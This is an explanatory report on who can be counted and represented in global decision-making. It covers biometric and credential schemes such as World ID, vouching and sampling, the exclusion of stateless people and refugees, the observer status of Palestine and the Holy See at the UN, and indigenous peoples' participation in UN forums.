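Officials can also block people from the system. In the state of Assam, about 2.7 million people gave their biometrics in 2019 while trying to get onto a register of citizens. The authorities froze the data, and many of these people could not get an Aadhaar number for years. In 2024 the state government said it would unblock about 935,000 of them.

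World ID does not depend on a government. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the project, originally called Worldcoin, and the company Tools for Humanity develops it. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes its Orb, a sphere that photographs a person's face and irises. Software turns the iris images into a code and checks that nobody has enrolled with that code before. The person then receives a World ID on their phone without giving a name or showing a document, so a stateless person could enrol as easily as anyone else who can reach an Orb.

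Few people have enrolled so far. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reports that Orbs had verified almost 18 million people by April 2026, against a goal of 1 billion. Those 18 million are about 0.2% of the world's population. People must enrol in person, and many may not want to give a company their biometrics.

World's iris check does not show who controls an account afterwards. Biometric Update reported that investigators in Thailand found a scheme that hired people to have their irises scanned to obtain coins for others to use. World can compare a live selfie with the picture taken by its Orb scanner, which makes an account harder to lend. But the account holder could still take the selfie and then vote as a buyer told them to.

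### Orders against World ID

Regulators have objected both to how World obtained consent and to the data it collected. World paid people in its own cryptocurrency to enroll. In *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), Kenya's High Court found that this payment had induced people to consent, and the Philippine privacy commission called the payment "undue influence". The coins were worth most to people with little money. Payment may therefore bring in people whom other schemes miss, but it also makes their consent more doubtful.

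The table gives the latest known action in places that have restricted World.

| Place | Date | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | May 2024 | Order to stop scanning faces and irises |
| Germany | December 2024 | Bavarian order to set up a deletion procedure that complies with EU law |
| Kenya | May 2025 | Court order to stop collecting biometrics and delete existing data |
| Indonesia | May 2025 | Suspension |
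| Philippines | October 2025 | Order to stop all data processing, which the company planned to appeal |
| Thailand | November 2025 | Order to stop scanning and delete 1.2 million scans |
| Brazil | By November 2025 | Ban |
| Spain | February 2026 | Warning without a penalty, after which the company's relaunch was postponed |

The Katiba Institute, which brought the case in Kenya, says World's data there has since been deleted. Adler and colleagues note that some governments have lifted earlier restrictions.

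The company replied that the Bavarian decision, reported by Euronews (2024), concerned an old method of storing iris codes in a database. Biometric Update explains that World now splits each code into three encrypted pieces and stores them separately. The company argues that this makes the data anonymous. The Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) doubted this in its *Advertencia* (2026), because the code is still used to confirm that a person is unique. It also found that the company had not settled whether the scans were necessary and proportionate, which includes considering alternatives without biometrics. The agency's doubt applies to any biometric scheme, since a scheme must keep something derived from a person's body to recognize someone who tries to enrol twice.

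The Record's *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data* lists Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and the Philippines as countries with earlier bans. Together with Thailand, they have about 740 million people, or 9% of the world's population. If a global consultation accepted only World IDs, anyone there who had not already enrolled would have to travel abroad to take part. Torpey reports that in October 2026 World was offering to put Orbs in its clients' offices, and that some of its first clients were financial firms. Other schemes are unlikely to miss those firms' employees.

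### Vouching

Vouching lets people enroll without a document or a scan. The organizers first admit some people they trust, and a newcomer can join once enough members confirm that they know the newcomer. Adler and colleagues consider vouching good evidence that someone exists but poor evidence that they have not enrolled before. A person's relatives and coworkers may not know each other, so each group could vouch for the same person under a different name. Software can look for suspicious patterns in who vouches for whom, but it will make mistakes.

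Another option is a "pseudonym party". Participants gather in as many places as necessary, and each receives one token. All the gatherings happen at the same hour so that nobody can collect tokens at two of them, but people who live far from a venue or are caring for someone will miss out.

Vouching excludes people who do not know any members. If the first members are mostly city dwellers with smartphones, a herder in a remote district may not know any of them. But a close-knit minority could enrol nearly all its people once a few had joined.

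### Personhood credentials

Under a proposal by Adler and colleagues, an issuer such as a government, charity or company could use documents, biometrics, vouching or a combination of these to give each person at most one credential. Holders could then use the credential to prove that they are a person without revealing who they are.

In one version, a person who enrols creates a secret private key and a matching public key, and the issuer adds the public key to a list. To take part in a vote, the person's phone uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has a private key matching some public key on the list, without revealing which one. The phone also calculates a code from the credential and the name of the vote. The same credential always gives the same code for that vote, so the organizers can spot a second attempt. It gives a different code everywhere else, so nobody can use these codes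 to link the person's activities, even if the issuer and the organizers work together. Credentials also expire or need renewal, which limits the use of stolen ones.

This would be safer than an ordinary identity check for someone who wanted to criticize their government. That safety depends on the cryptography being secure, and the issuer might still know who had enrolled.

Adler and colleagues designed their proposal to stop mass deception, and one feature would cause problems in a vote. They want several issuers, so that none becomes too powerful, and each can give a person one credential. This is good enough for a discussion forum, where three accounts do much less harm than 3,000. But if a global body accepted one issuer that checked passports, one that checked tax numbers and one that scanned irises, some people could vote three times, while a stateless person might get only one vote.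 Accepting a single issuer would prevent repeat voting, but that issuer could then invent voters or refuse real ones. Adler and colleagues also warn that a hostile government could keep dissidents from getting credentials, for example by controlling the necessary hardware.

### How exclusion and duplicates can change a result

Suppose a city and a remote region have 1,000 adults each. A strict document check wrongly excludes 2% of the adults in the city and 30% in the region, leaving 980 people who can vote in the city and 700 in the region. The city's share of the vote rises from 50% to 58%.

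Suppose 35% of adults in the city and 70% of adults in the region support a proposal, and the people excluded share their neighbours' views. A looser check that also accepts vouching reduces the region's exclusions to 10%, but it may admit duplicate registrations.

| | No exclusions | Strict check | Looser check | Looser check with 67 duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City voices | 1,000 | 980 | 980 | 980 |
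| Region voices | 1,000 | 700 | 900 | 900 |
| Votes for | 1,050 | 833 | 973 | 973 |
| Votes against | 950 | 847 | 907 | 974 |

With the strict check, a proposal that most people support fails even though nobody has cheated. The looser check lets 200 more people vote, and the proposal passes. But if opponents cast 67 extra votes, 3.4% of the total, the proposal fails again.

Duplicates would do no harm here if each side had them in proportion to its support. They change results when one side organizes them, and people have more reason to do that when a vote is binding. Poverty and distance exclude people even when nobody organizes it. A looser check is therefore easier to defend for an advisory consultation than for a vote that allocates money.

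The body could instead keep the strict check and count each person from the region who passes it as 1.43 people, which would restore the region's half of the vote. This weighting requires a reliable figure for the region's population, which many indigenous peoples do not have. It also assumes that people without papers think like neighbours who have them, which is doubtful on questions such as whether services should require ID.

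### Kenyans in the refugee database

A duplicate check can wrongly exclude someone even when the match is correct. During droughts in the 2000s, ethnic Somali families with Kenyan citizenship in north-eastern Kenya registered at nearby refugee camps for food, health care and schooling. *Stateless at Home* (Okata, 2026) reports that UNHCR introduced fingerprinting there in 2007 and that the government took over the database in 2016. When the children grew up and applied for identity cards, their fingerprints matched refugee records and officials turned them away. One of them, Amina Saida, showed her parents' Kenyan identity cards, but the registrar said she was from Somalia.

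Haki na Sheria, a local human rights organization, believes that more than 40,000 Kenyans may have been registered as refugees. Without an identity card, they cannot register a SIM card or get a formal job. Human Rights Watch (2025) adds that they could not open a bank account, get a driving licence or receive government benefits.

In *Haki na Sheria Initiative & 3 others v Attorney General* (2025), the High Court of Kenya ruled that Kenyan citizens who had registered as refugees had not lost their citizenship by doing so. It ordered the authorities to take everyone who had passed vetting off the refugee database within 60 days, and to resume vetting the others. It declined to declare people citizens before they had been vetted.

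By April 2026, the government said it had cleared at least 14,000 people and had 26,000 left. But in their 2021 petition, the petitioners put the number cleared in two counties at 19,714, so it is hard to tell how much progress the government has made. Clearance also did not always lead to a card. Adan Gure passed vetting in 2020 and still had no card when Okata interviewed him.

The fingerprints correctly showed that the same person was in two sets of records, but not which record was wrong. A global scheme that treated every match as fraud would repeat Kenya's mistake. It could instead merge the two records, leaving the person with one voice.

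### The dispute over Rohingya data

The Rohingya whose details Bangladesh passed to Myanmar had given those details to UNHCR to get help. Human Rights Watch (2021) interviewed 24 of these refugees. One said a UNHCR officer had asked whether he agreed to share his data with Myanmar, but he felt unable to refuse because he needed the Smart Card that gave access to aid. UNHCR staff told Human Rights Watch that they had not discussed specific risks with refugees before registering them. Human Rights Watch also accused UNHCR of skipping a data impact assessment that its own policies required, according to Biometric Update's *UNHCR shared Rohingya biometric data ‘without consent’*.

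UNHCR replied that it had put no Rohingya at risk. Twenty-four interviews cannot show how many of the roughly 830,000 refugees misunderstood what they were agreeing to, but the staff's account suggests that the problem went beyond a few careless officers.

UNHCR's *Privacy Notice* for refugees in Bangladesh now allows UNHCR to give a person's data to Myanmar only if the person has made an informed, voluntary decision to return and UNHCR judges that conditions there are suitable. This should prevent some future harm, but Myanmar still has the data it received earlier, and people cannot change their fingerprints. Anyone enrolling refugees in a global consultation should at least keep it completely separate from aid, so that refugees can refuse without losing anything.

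### Community attestation and sampling

Communities could also certify their own members. This suits indigenous peoples, since belonging already depends partly on acceptance by the group, and it can reach people officials have never registered. But leaders could leave out critics or women who married outsiders, and they could invent members if a longer list brought more votes. People with parents from two communities might appear on both lists.

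A global body could reduce the incentive to invent members by fixing each community's weight in advance, using an independent population estimate. Extra names would add nothing to the community's weight, though they could still change the result of a vote within it. Random visits could check whether people on the membership list exist, and an appeals panel outside the community could hear from those left off. These safeguards would cost money, and the panel would need some independent evidence of who belongs.

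A random sample is the better choice when a body only wants to know what people think, including about the values of AI systems, because it needs no register. Researchers choose places at random from a map, and interviewers visit randomly chosen homes there and select one adult at random in each. Without enrolment, nobody can register twice, and interviewers do not need to see identity documents or keep names.

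Sampling also leaves people out. Interviewers may be unable to enter a war zone or a closed camp, and lists of homes miss people who sleep outdoors or move with their herds. Even a perfectly random sample of 10,000 people worldwide would include only five or six of the 4.5 million in UNHCR's stateless total, too few to describe the group's views. People cannot volunteer for a random sample, so someone with a serious objection to a decision could raise it only if an interviewer happened to choose them.

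## Observer status for Palestine and the Holy See

Surveys can record what people outside the state system think, but governments cast the votes at the United Nations. One way a people without a member state can raise objections there is through observer status, which lets it take part in an international body without membership or a vote. Palestine and the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, are observer states in the General Assembly.

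### What observers lack

The UN Charter does not mention observers. According to the United Nations' *About Permanent Observers*, their status rests "purely on practice", which began in 1946 when the Secretary-General accepted an observer from Switzerland. Austria, Finland, Italy and Japan also had observers before they became members, and Switzerland did not join until 2002. A non-member state can apply for observer status if it belongs to at least one of the UN's specialized agencies. Observers can attend most meetings and see most documents.

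Since the Charter sets no rules for observers, the Assembly can give each one different rights, and no permanent member of the Security Council can veto its decision. But only members can vote in the Assembly, so they alone decide on resolutions, the UN budget and new members, and elect states to the Security Council, the Economic and Social Council and the Human Rights Council. Only members can stand for those seats or ask for a special session of the Assembly.

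### Palestine's path from 1974 to 2012

In October 1974, the Assembly invited the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), an umbrella group of Palestinian political and armed movements, to take part in its debates as the representative of the Palestinian people. It granted the PLO observer status the next month, although the PLO did not govern any part of Palestine at the time.

The PLO's parliament in exile proclaimed a State of Palestine in November 1988. When the United States refused a visa to the PLO's chairman, Yasser Arafat, the UN General Assembly moved its debate on Palestine to Geneva. It acknowledged the proclamation that December and began using the name "Palestine" instead of "Palestine Liberation Organization", but it did not change the delegation's status.

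The next changes came in July 1998, by a vote of 124 to 4 with 10 abstentions, according to ECF's *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 52/250 (1998)*. The text, UN General Assembly's *Participation of Palestine in the UN expanded*, let Palestine speak in the general debate, where national leaders give yearly speeches, and reply to other speakers. Palestine could also co-sponsor resolutions, but only on Palestinian and Middle East issues, and the Assembly would vote on these resolutions only if a member asked. In debates on other subjects, Palestine could speak only after every member on the list had spoken.

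Palestine applied for full UN membership in September 2011. The Security Council never voted on the application because its members disagreed about it, according to *Palestine as a Non-Member Observer State at the United Nations*. Palestine then turned to the General Assembly, which made it a "non-member observer State" on 29 November 2012 by 138 votes to 9, with 41 abstentions. The Assembly's *Status of Palestine in the United Nations* (2012) notes that 132 UN members had recognized Palestine by then.

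The change of status raised the question of who would speak for Palestinians living outside the state's territory. The PLO claims to represent all Palestinians, including refugees in Lebanon or Jordan, while a state might represent only its territory. Guy Goodwin-Gill, a specialist in refugee law, warned in 2011 that refugees could lose their representation if the state replaced the PLO at the UN. The Assembly's resolution therefore preserved the PLO's role. In practice the same delegation represents the PLO and the state, since the PLO's executive committee also acts as the state's provisional government.

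### The 2024 veto and resolution ES-10/23

Palestine revived its application in April 2024. Twelve of the Security Council's fifteen members voted for it on 18 April, but the United States vetoed it. On 10 May the Assembly adopted resolution ES-10/23 by 143 votes to 9, with 25 abstentions. Two of the nine opponents, Nauru and Palau, have about 30,000 people between them.

The UN General Assembly's *Admission of new Members to the United Nations* (2024) declared that Palestine met the Charter's conditions for membership and asked the Security Council to reconsider the matter "favourably". It cited the International Court of Justice's 1948 opinion against adding to those conditions. According to UN News' *UN General Assembly presses Security Council to give ‘favourable consideration’*, US ambassador Robert Wood said that statehood would come from direct negotiations and that a new application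 would meet "a similar outcome". Palestine's supporters could call negotiations an extra condition. The United States could answer that the Charter requires members to be states and that it doubts Palestine is one yet.

An annex to the resolution gave Palestine most of a member's other rights from September 2024. Its delegates now sit among the members in alphabetical order and speak on general subjects in the order they ask to speak. They can speak for groups of states, submit proposals and amendments on any subject, add items to the agenda, ask for a vote and challenge the chair's rulings. They can also hold office in the Assembly and its main committees. The United Nations' *Implementation of General Assembly resolution ES-10/23* (2024) explains that these offices include the presidency of the Assembly, and that Palestine can vote at UN conferences open to all states.

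But the annex expressly denied Palestine the right to vote in the Assembly or to stand for election to UN organs. A Palestinian could therefore preside over Assembly votes in which Palestine could not take part.

Palestine soon used its right to submit proposals. On 18 September 2024 the Assembly adopted the first resolution that Palestine had introduced itself, which demanded that Israel end its occupation within 12 months. The vote was 124 to 14, with 43 abstentions, so a Palestinian vote would not have changed the result. Israel did not comply. The ban on candidacy may be a greater disadvantage to Palestine than the lack of a vote, because Palestine cannot seek a seat on bodies such as the Human Rights Council, however many governments support it.

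Israel's ambassador objected that the Assembly was bypassing the Security Council in violation of the Charter. Hungary argued more narrowly that the Assembly could not declare Palestine qualified for membership unless the Council had first recommended it (United Nations, 2024). The International Court of Justice advised in 1950 that the Assembly cannot admit a state without the Council's recommendation. However, the Assembly did not admit Palestine, and the Secretary-General's note on the resolution confirms that its status did not change. France voted in favour partly because the text reserved the rights to vote and to stand for election for member states.

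Israel also argued that the Palestinian Authority, which has limited self-rule in the West Bank, does not control its territory. This was largely true, but if lack of control were decisive, an occupying power could keep a people out of the UN by continuing the occupation. In *Recognition of Palestine, the International Law of Statelessness, and International Refugee Law* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Eric Fripp quotes Crawford's view that self-determination may justify giving some entities a higher status than their effective control would suggest.

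Other territories would find it hard to rely on this resolution, because the Assembly granted the new rights "on an exceptional basis and without setting a precedent". That wording made it easier for governments with separatist movements at home to vote for the resolution.

### Recognition and visas in 2025 and 2026

Australia, Britain, Canada and Portugal recognized Palestine on 21 September 2025, and France and several smaller European states followed the next day. Al-Monitor's *Palestinian state more distant than ever, a year after recognition* (2026) counts ten new recognitions and a total of about 157 of the 193 UN members. The news agency AFP initially counted at least 151 because it was waiting for three African countries to confirm their positions, according to Politis' *Most of UN Now Recognises the State of Palestine*. UNRIC's *Recognition of Palestine* (2025) adds that Hungary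 and Czechia now dispute that their earlier recognition still stands.

Four of the five permanent members of the Security Council now recognize Palestine. The exception is the United States, whose veto is enough to keep Palestine from becoming a UN member.

Recognition did not improve daily life in the West Bank either. Al-Monitor reports that a year later, violence by Israeli settlers had soared and the Palestinian Authority was weaker. Recognition also did not give Palestinians a nationality. Fripp points out that Palestine has no nationality law, so Palestinians without another nationality are still stateless even if Palestine is a state. He warns that officials who overlook this could deny them the 1954 convention's protection for stateless people.

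The United States also gains influence from hosting the UN's headquarters in New York. Before the General Assembly's session in September 2025, it denied or revoked the visas of senior Palestinian officials, including President Mahmoud Abbas, though not those of the permanent delegation. The Assembly regretted this decision in *Participation by the State of Palestine during the eightieth session* (2025), citing the UN's hosting agreement with the United States, and let Abbas send a recorded speech. The same thing happened in September 2026, when members approved another recorded speech by 152 votes to 3, with 4 abstentions (Gulf Times, *UN General Assembly votes in favor of allowing Palestinian participation*, 2026).

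The threat of losing visas also limited Palestine's new right to hold office. The Palestinian ambassador, Riyad Mansour, withdrew from the race for Assembly president in February 2026 after US lobbying, according to a US diplomatic cable described in Arab News' *Trump administration pressures Palestinian UN envoy* (2026). He then ran for vice-president, a post whose holders sometimes chair meetings. The cable instructed American diplomats to warn that the delegation could lose its visas unless he dropped this bid too. It argued that his candidacy "fuels tensions" and could undermine President Donald Trump's peace plan for Gaza. Mansour withdrew in May, and Lebanon took his place. NHPR's *Palestinians drop bid for a senior U.N. role after U.S. pressure* (2026) cites a source who told NPR that he would not run for the next two years.

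On 1 December 2026 the Assembly adopted another resolution on the peaceful settlement of the question of Palestine by an overwhelming majority, according to Gulf Times' *UNGA adopts resolution on peaceful settlement of Palestine by overwhelming majority* (2026), but Palestine still could not vote on it.

### UNESCO and treaties open to "all States"

Palestine had more success with UN agencies, where no state has a veto. UNESCO can admit a state outside the UN if two thirds of its members voting agree. It admitted Palestine in October 2011 by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions.

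American laws from the early 1990s bar payments to UN bodies that give the Palestinians full membership. The United States therefore stopped paying its UNESCO dues, about 22% of the agency's budget, and UNESCO had to freeze hiring and cut programmes. The United States lost its vote there in 2013 because of the unpaid dues. It announced its withdrawal in 2017, rejoined in 2023, and announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of December 2026.

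The threat of losing American money discourages other agencies from following UNESCO. It also helps explain the limits in ES-10/23. One of the laws applies to any UN body that gives the PLO "the same standing as member states", and the US delegate told the Assembly in May 2024 that Palestine did not have that standing. Full voting rights would have made that position hard to maintain, and the United States is one of the largest contributors to the UN budget.

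UNESCO membership also helped Palestine join treaties, because many are open to any member of a UN agency. Others are open to "all States". The Secretary-General, who administers these treaties, follows the Assembly's practice on which entities are states. After the 2012 vote, the UN's chief lawyer concluded that Palestine could join such treaties (O'Brien (2012), in *Issues related to General Assembly resolution 67/19 on the status of Palestine*).

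Palestine joined the International Criminal Court in 2015 and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in 2018. The court can therefore prosecute crimes committed on Palestinian territory, and in November 2024 its judges issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Palestine can also vote when the court's member states elect judges, although it cannot vote in the General Assembly.

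The Secretary-General's list for "all States" treaties adds Palestine, the Holy See, the Cook Islands and Niue to the UN members, for a total of 197. The Cook Islands and Niue are self-governing Pacific territories linked to New Zealand. A global body that used this list could include Palestine without waiting for the Security Council. But if it gave every state one vote, Niue's vote would represent fewer than 2,000 people, and Taiwan and Kosovo would still have no vote.

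Kosovo has found this route harder, because a territory that avoids the veto still needs the support of most governments. Kosovo belongs to the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, both specialized agencies, but it is not an observer in the Assembly. In 2015 it fell three votes short of joining UNESCO.

### The Holy See

The Holy See is legally distinct from Vatican City, the 44-hectare state in Rome that it governs. Italy took the pope's remaining territory in 1870, and Vatican City was not created until 1929, but the Holy See still exchanged ambassadors and signed treaties with other governments in the years between. It has been a permanent observer at the UN since 1964 and has chosen not to apply for membership, in keeping with its policy of staying out of political rivalries between states.

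The Assembly set out the Holy See's rights in a resolution adopted by consensus in July 2004. These rights resemble those Palestine received in 1998, including the right to join the general debate. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* placed the Holy See after member states and before Palestine in the speaking order. It also confirmed that the Holy See could vote in the Assembly's elections of judges for the tribunals on the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, a rare exception to the rule that observers do not vote there.

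Since 2024, Palestine has had more rights than the Holy See.

| Right in the Assembly | Holy See, from 2004 | Palestine, from 1998 | Palestine, from 2024 | Member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seating | After members | After members | Among members | Among members |
| Speaking on general subjects | After members | After members | In order of request | In order of request |
| Sponsoring resolutions | If they mention the Holy See | On the Middle East | On any subject | On any subject |
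| Holding Assembly office | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Voting on resolutions | No | No | No | Yes |
| Standing for UN councils | No | No | No | Yes |

Vatican City has only a few hundred citizens, mostly clergy, diplomats and Swiss Guards, who generally hold citizenship only while they have a post there. The Catholic Church has about 1.4 billion members, but they are citizens of other countries, whose governments already count them. The cardinals elect the pope, and other Catholics have no vote.

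In 1999 an American organization, Catholics for a Free Choice, started a campaign to have the UN review the Holy See's status. It argued that the Holy See is the government of a religion, not a country, and should take part as a non-governmental organization like other religious bodies. It objected particularly to the Holy See participating in UN conferences as a state. At the 1994 population conference in Cairo, the Holy See and a few allies held up negotiations for days over wording on abortion. Delegates wanted a consensus, so a few delegations had far more influence than they would have had in a vote.

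Defenders replied that the Holy See's legal status is centuries older than the UN and does not depend on how many citizens Vatican City has. The Holy See has diplomatic relations with more than 180 states. In 2000 the US House of Representatives voted 416 to 1 to support its place at the UN, and the Assembly's 2004 resolution strengthened that place. The Holy See welcomed the resolution as reflecting values it shared with the UN, including the protection of human rights (Holy See 2004).

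Defenders of the Holy See's observer status have a better legal argument than the campaigners against it, since governments decide whom to treat as a state and nearly all of them treat the Holy See as one. But its legal status does not show that it represents Catholics, many of whom disagree with its teaching on contraception. The campaigners' argument is strongest when a conference works by consensus, because the Holy See can then influence the result without showing that many people agree with it. No other religion has comparable standing at the UN, though no other religion has a central government that so many states recognize.

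### Status without population or territory

The European Union, whose 27 members have about 450 million people, is also an observer, and has been since 1974 under its present and earlier names. Since 2011, its representatives have been able to join the general debate and present proposals that its members have agreed on. They cannot vote, but people in the EU are already represented by their own governments' votes, and giving the EU another would count them twice.

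The Sovereign Order of Malta, a Catholic order that runs hospitals and relief work, governed Malta until Napoleon expelled it in 1798. It now has about 13,500 members and some buildings in Rome, and it exchanges ambassadors with more than 110 states. The Assembly made it an observer in 1994, as an "entity" rather than a state.

| | People | Territory | Status in the Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauru | 12,000 | Governs an island | Member |
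| Palestine | 5.5 million | Mostly under Israeli control | Observer state |
| Holy See | A few hundred citizens | Governs 44 hectares | Observer state |
| Order of Malta | 13,500 members | Buildings only | Observer |
| European Union | 450 million | Its members' territory | Observer |
| Taiwan | 23 million | Governs itself | None |

Neither population nor control of territory explains these differences. Taiwan has almost 2,000 times as many people as Nauru and controls its territory just as effectively, but Nauru has a vote and Taiwan has no status. The Order of Malta governs no territory, but it can send a representative to meetings that Taiwan's government cannot attend.

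Whether existing members are willing to accept an entity explains much more. The Order of Malta threatens no one's borders, and a seat for the Holy See does not require Italy to give up land. Accepting Taiwan would mean a confrontation with China. Palestine's claims are as disputed as Taiwan's, but most governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America have supported it for decades.

Observer status is easier to get than membership because it needs only a majority in the General Assembly, but all the voters there are states. In 2013, the International Indian Treaty Council told indigenous nations interested in observer status that finding governments willing to sponsor and vote for them would be a difficult and perhaps long political process.

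## Indigenous peoples in United Nations forums

Indigenous peoples can speak in some UN bodies without a government to sponsor them, which Deskaheh could not do at the League. They have taken part in a few meetings on indigenous affairs since the 1980s, and in 2007 the General Assembly declared that they have the right to choose their own representatives. But the bodies where they can speak without a sponsor only give advice, and in most other UN meetings an indigenous government has to attend as a non-governmental organization (NGO).

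### The 2007 Declaration

The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples took more than twenty years to negotiate. In 2006 Namibia, acting for African governments that feared the declaration would encourage secession, persuaded the General Assembly to postpone a vote. The Assembly adopted a revised text on 13 September 2007 by 144 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it. All four later endorsed it, and in 2021 Canada passed a law requiring its government to make federal law consistent with the declaration. General Assembly declarations do not bind governments, so the declaration's effect depends largely on national measures like Canada's law.

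Article 3 of the Declaration says that indigenous peoples have the right to self-determination. Its wording comes from the two main UN human rights treaties of 1966, with "Indigenous peoples" in place of "All peoples". Article 4 describes autonomy in internal and local affairs, and Article 46, which the drafters strengthened to satisfy African governments, rules out any action that would break up a state. Most lawyers therefore read the Declaration as supporting self-government within existing borders. Under Article 36, a people divided by a border has the right to stay in contact and cooperate across it, including for political purposes. This would let the two halves of P in the earlier example work together but would not give them a joint vote.

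Article 18 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples gives indigenous peoples the right to take part in decisions that would affect their rights, through representatives "chosen by themselves in accordance with their own procedures". A people may choose them by election, inheritance or consensus, and the state has no role in the choice. Under Article 19, governments must consult a people's own institutions before they adopt laws that may affect it. The aim is to obtain the people's free, prior and informed consent, which means agreement given without pressure, in advance and with full information. Governments disagree about whether they may go ahead if the people refuses. Under Article 41, the UN is to establish ways for indigenous peoples to take part on issues affecting them, but the article does not specify a seat or a vote.

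### The Permanent Forum and the Expert Mechanism

Two UN bodies deal only with indigenous peoples. The Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues advises the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), which has 54 member states. The Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples advises the Human Rights Council, which has 47.

| | Permanent Forum | Expert Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2000 | 2007, with a wider mandate from 2016 |
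| Members | 16 experts | 7 experts, up from 5 before 2016 |
| Who chooses them | ECOSOC elects eight from government nominees, and its president appoints eight after consulting indigenous organizations | The Human Rights Council appoints one from each region |
| Subjects | Development, culture, environment, education, health and human rights | Human rights |
| Yearly session | Two weeks, usually in New York | One week in Geneva |

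Members of both bodies serve as individuals rather than as delegates of a government or a people. The seven regions are Africa, the Arctic, Asia, Central and South America with the Caribbean, Eastern Europe with Russia and Central Asia, North America, and the Pacific. Each region has one of the Forum's eight indigenous seats, and the three most populous take turns holding the eighth. Giving regions equal weight, like giving states equal weight, underrepresents large populations. Most of the world's indigenous people live in Asia and the Pacific, which are only two of the seven regions.

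Governments, UN agencies, NGOs and indigenous organizations can all speak at the sessions, and indigenous organizations can register without NGO status at the UN. Speakers have little time. In July 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, the Expert Mechanism's chair stopped the speaker for the Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus mid-sentence after two minutes.

The Forum sends its recommendations to ECOSOC, UN agencies and governments. The Expert Mechanism sends the Human Rights Council an annual report and a study, such as the one on data discussed earlier. Since 2016 it has also been able to advise states and indigenous peoples that ask for help, and to arrange talks between them if both sides agree. After one such request, Sweden returned a sacred deer head to the Yaqui people of Mexico in 2023.

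The Forum and the Expert Mechanism can advise governments and agencies but cannot require them to act on that advice. Neither body can rule on a complaint, and the Expert Mechanism is not allowed to adopt resolutions.

### What is known of the Forum's effect

When ECOSOC founded the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, it planned an evaluation after five years. The first comprehensive assessment, the Forum's *A Systemic Assessment Report*, came out in April 2026. Current and former members prepared it without pay. They circulated a questionnaire in five languages through indigenous networks and received more than 200 responses.

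The published percentages may cover only about half of these responses, since nearly all of them match what 99 answers would produce. The regional shares, for example, correspond to 33 people from Africa, 26 from Asia, 17 from Central and South America and the Caribbean, ten from North America, seven from the Pacific, and three from each of the other two regions, for a total of exactly 99. One of those two regions is the Arctic, and three people are too few to represent it.

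About two thirds of respondents considered the Forum very or somewhat effective in advancing indigenous rights, and similar shares valued it for advocacy and as a place for dialogue. They were much less satisfied with the follow-up to its recommendations. Some 48% thought the recommendations were rarely implemented, 33% thought they sometimes were, and only 6% believed there was a clear way to track them.

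These are opinions about implementation, mostly from people who already knew the Forum. A count of the recommendations that governments and agencies have carried out would be better evidence, but nobody knows even how many recommendations there have been. The volunteers estimate between 1,000 and 2,000, scattered through 25 annual reports. It would be hard to show whether the Forum has succeeded or failed without first listing them.

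Some of the Forum's recommendations have clearly had results. The General Assembly made 2019 the International Year of Indigenous Languages after the Forum proposed it. Respondents gave examples of other UN bodies using the Forum's recommendations on pesticides and on the return of human remains. These successes mostly concern culture or the work of UN agencies. Respondents complained that mining and other projects continued on indigenous land whatever the Forum recommended.

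Many of them also complained that the same organizations and individuals attend every year and that some delegates answer to no community. The risk that the loudest organization will speak for a people therefore exists even in a body that states do not control.

### Visas, money and reprisals

Just over half the respondents had never attended a session of the Forum in person. The most common obstacle was travel costs (55%), followed by registration procedures (30%), lack of information (29%) and visas (27%). A UN Voluntary Fund pays for some people to attend UN meetings, but its means are limited. It supported 14 participants at one meeting in Geneva in July 2024 and 20 at another that October. Late funding decisions can leave people too little time to get a visa. Some who travel a long way do not know whether they will be able to speak.

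Because the Forum meets in New York, the United States can keep representatives out by refusing visas, as it has done with Palestinian officials. At its 2026 session the Forum called on the United States by name to let indigenous participants in. Respondents asked for regional meetings, which would be cheaper and need fewer American visas, but fewer of the diplomats who negotiate UN resolutions would attend.

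Those who do attend may face retaliation at home. In the UN Human Rights Council's *Human rights and Indigenous Peoples* (2024), governments condemned an increase in reprisals against indigenous representatives who take part in UN meetings. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, told the Expert Mechanism in July 2026 that at least 15% of the human rights defenders killed or forcibly disappeared between 2023 and 2025 were indigenous, more than twice the indigenous share of the world's population. He also mentioned Brooklyn Rivera, a leader of Nicaragua's Miskito people, who had died in detention about six weeks earlier. In 2023 Nicaragua had refused to let Rivera back in after he attended the Permanent Forum. He returned secretly, and the police arrested him that September.

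Pablo Miss, chair of the Voluntary Fund's board, warned governments in 2024 that threats against the people the fund supports were increasing and that wider participation would expose more people to them. Some respondents to the Forum's survey reported harassment by state officials at the Forum itself.

### Governments that attend as NGOs

Outside these two bodies, an indigenous institution has usually needed either consultative status, which ECOSOC grants to NGOs, or an NGO with that status willing to register its delegates. The Grand Council of the Crees, which negotiated a treaty with Canada and Quebec on behalf of the Cree people, has taken part in UN meetings as an NGO for decades. NGO status lets such an institution speak but puts a people's government in the same category as a campaign group.

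States also decide which organizations get in. A committee of 19 states reviews applications for consultative status, and any member can delay an application by asking more questions. India's questions helped delay the International Dalit Solidarity Network, which opposes caste discrimination, for 15 years until ECOSOC approved it in 2022. An indigenous people in conflict with its own government could expect similar treatment.

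The attempt to create a separate status began at the World Conference on Indigenous Peoples in 2014, where the General Assembly promised to consider ways for indigenous peoples' own institutions to take part in UN meetings on issues affecting them. Governments could not agree on how to do this, and in September 2017 the Assembly adopted resolution 71/321, which provided for three more hearings. The pandemic delayed the last hearing until April 2023, according to the UN General Assembly's *PGA Summary Interactive Hearing with Indigenous Peoples 20 April 2023* (2023). In September 2024 the Assembly decided to return to the subject at its 80th session, this time "with the aim of adopting procedural and institutional steps".

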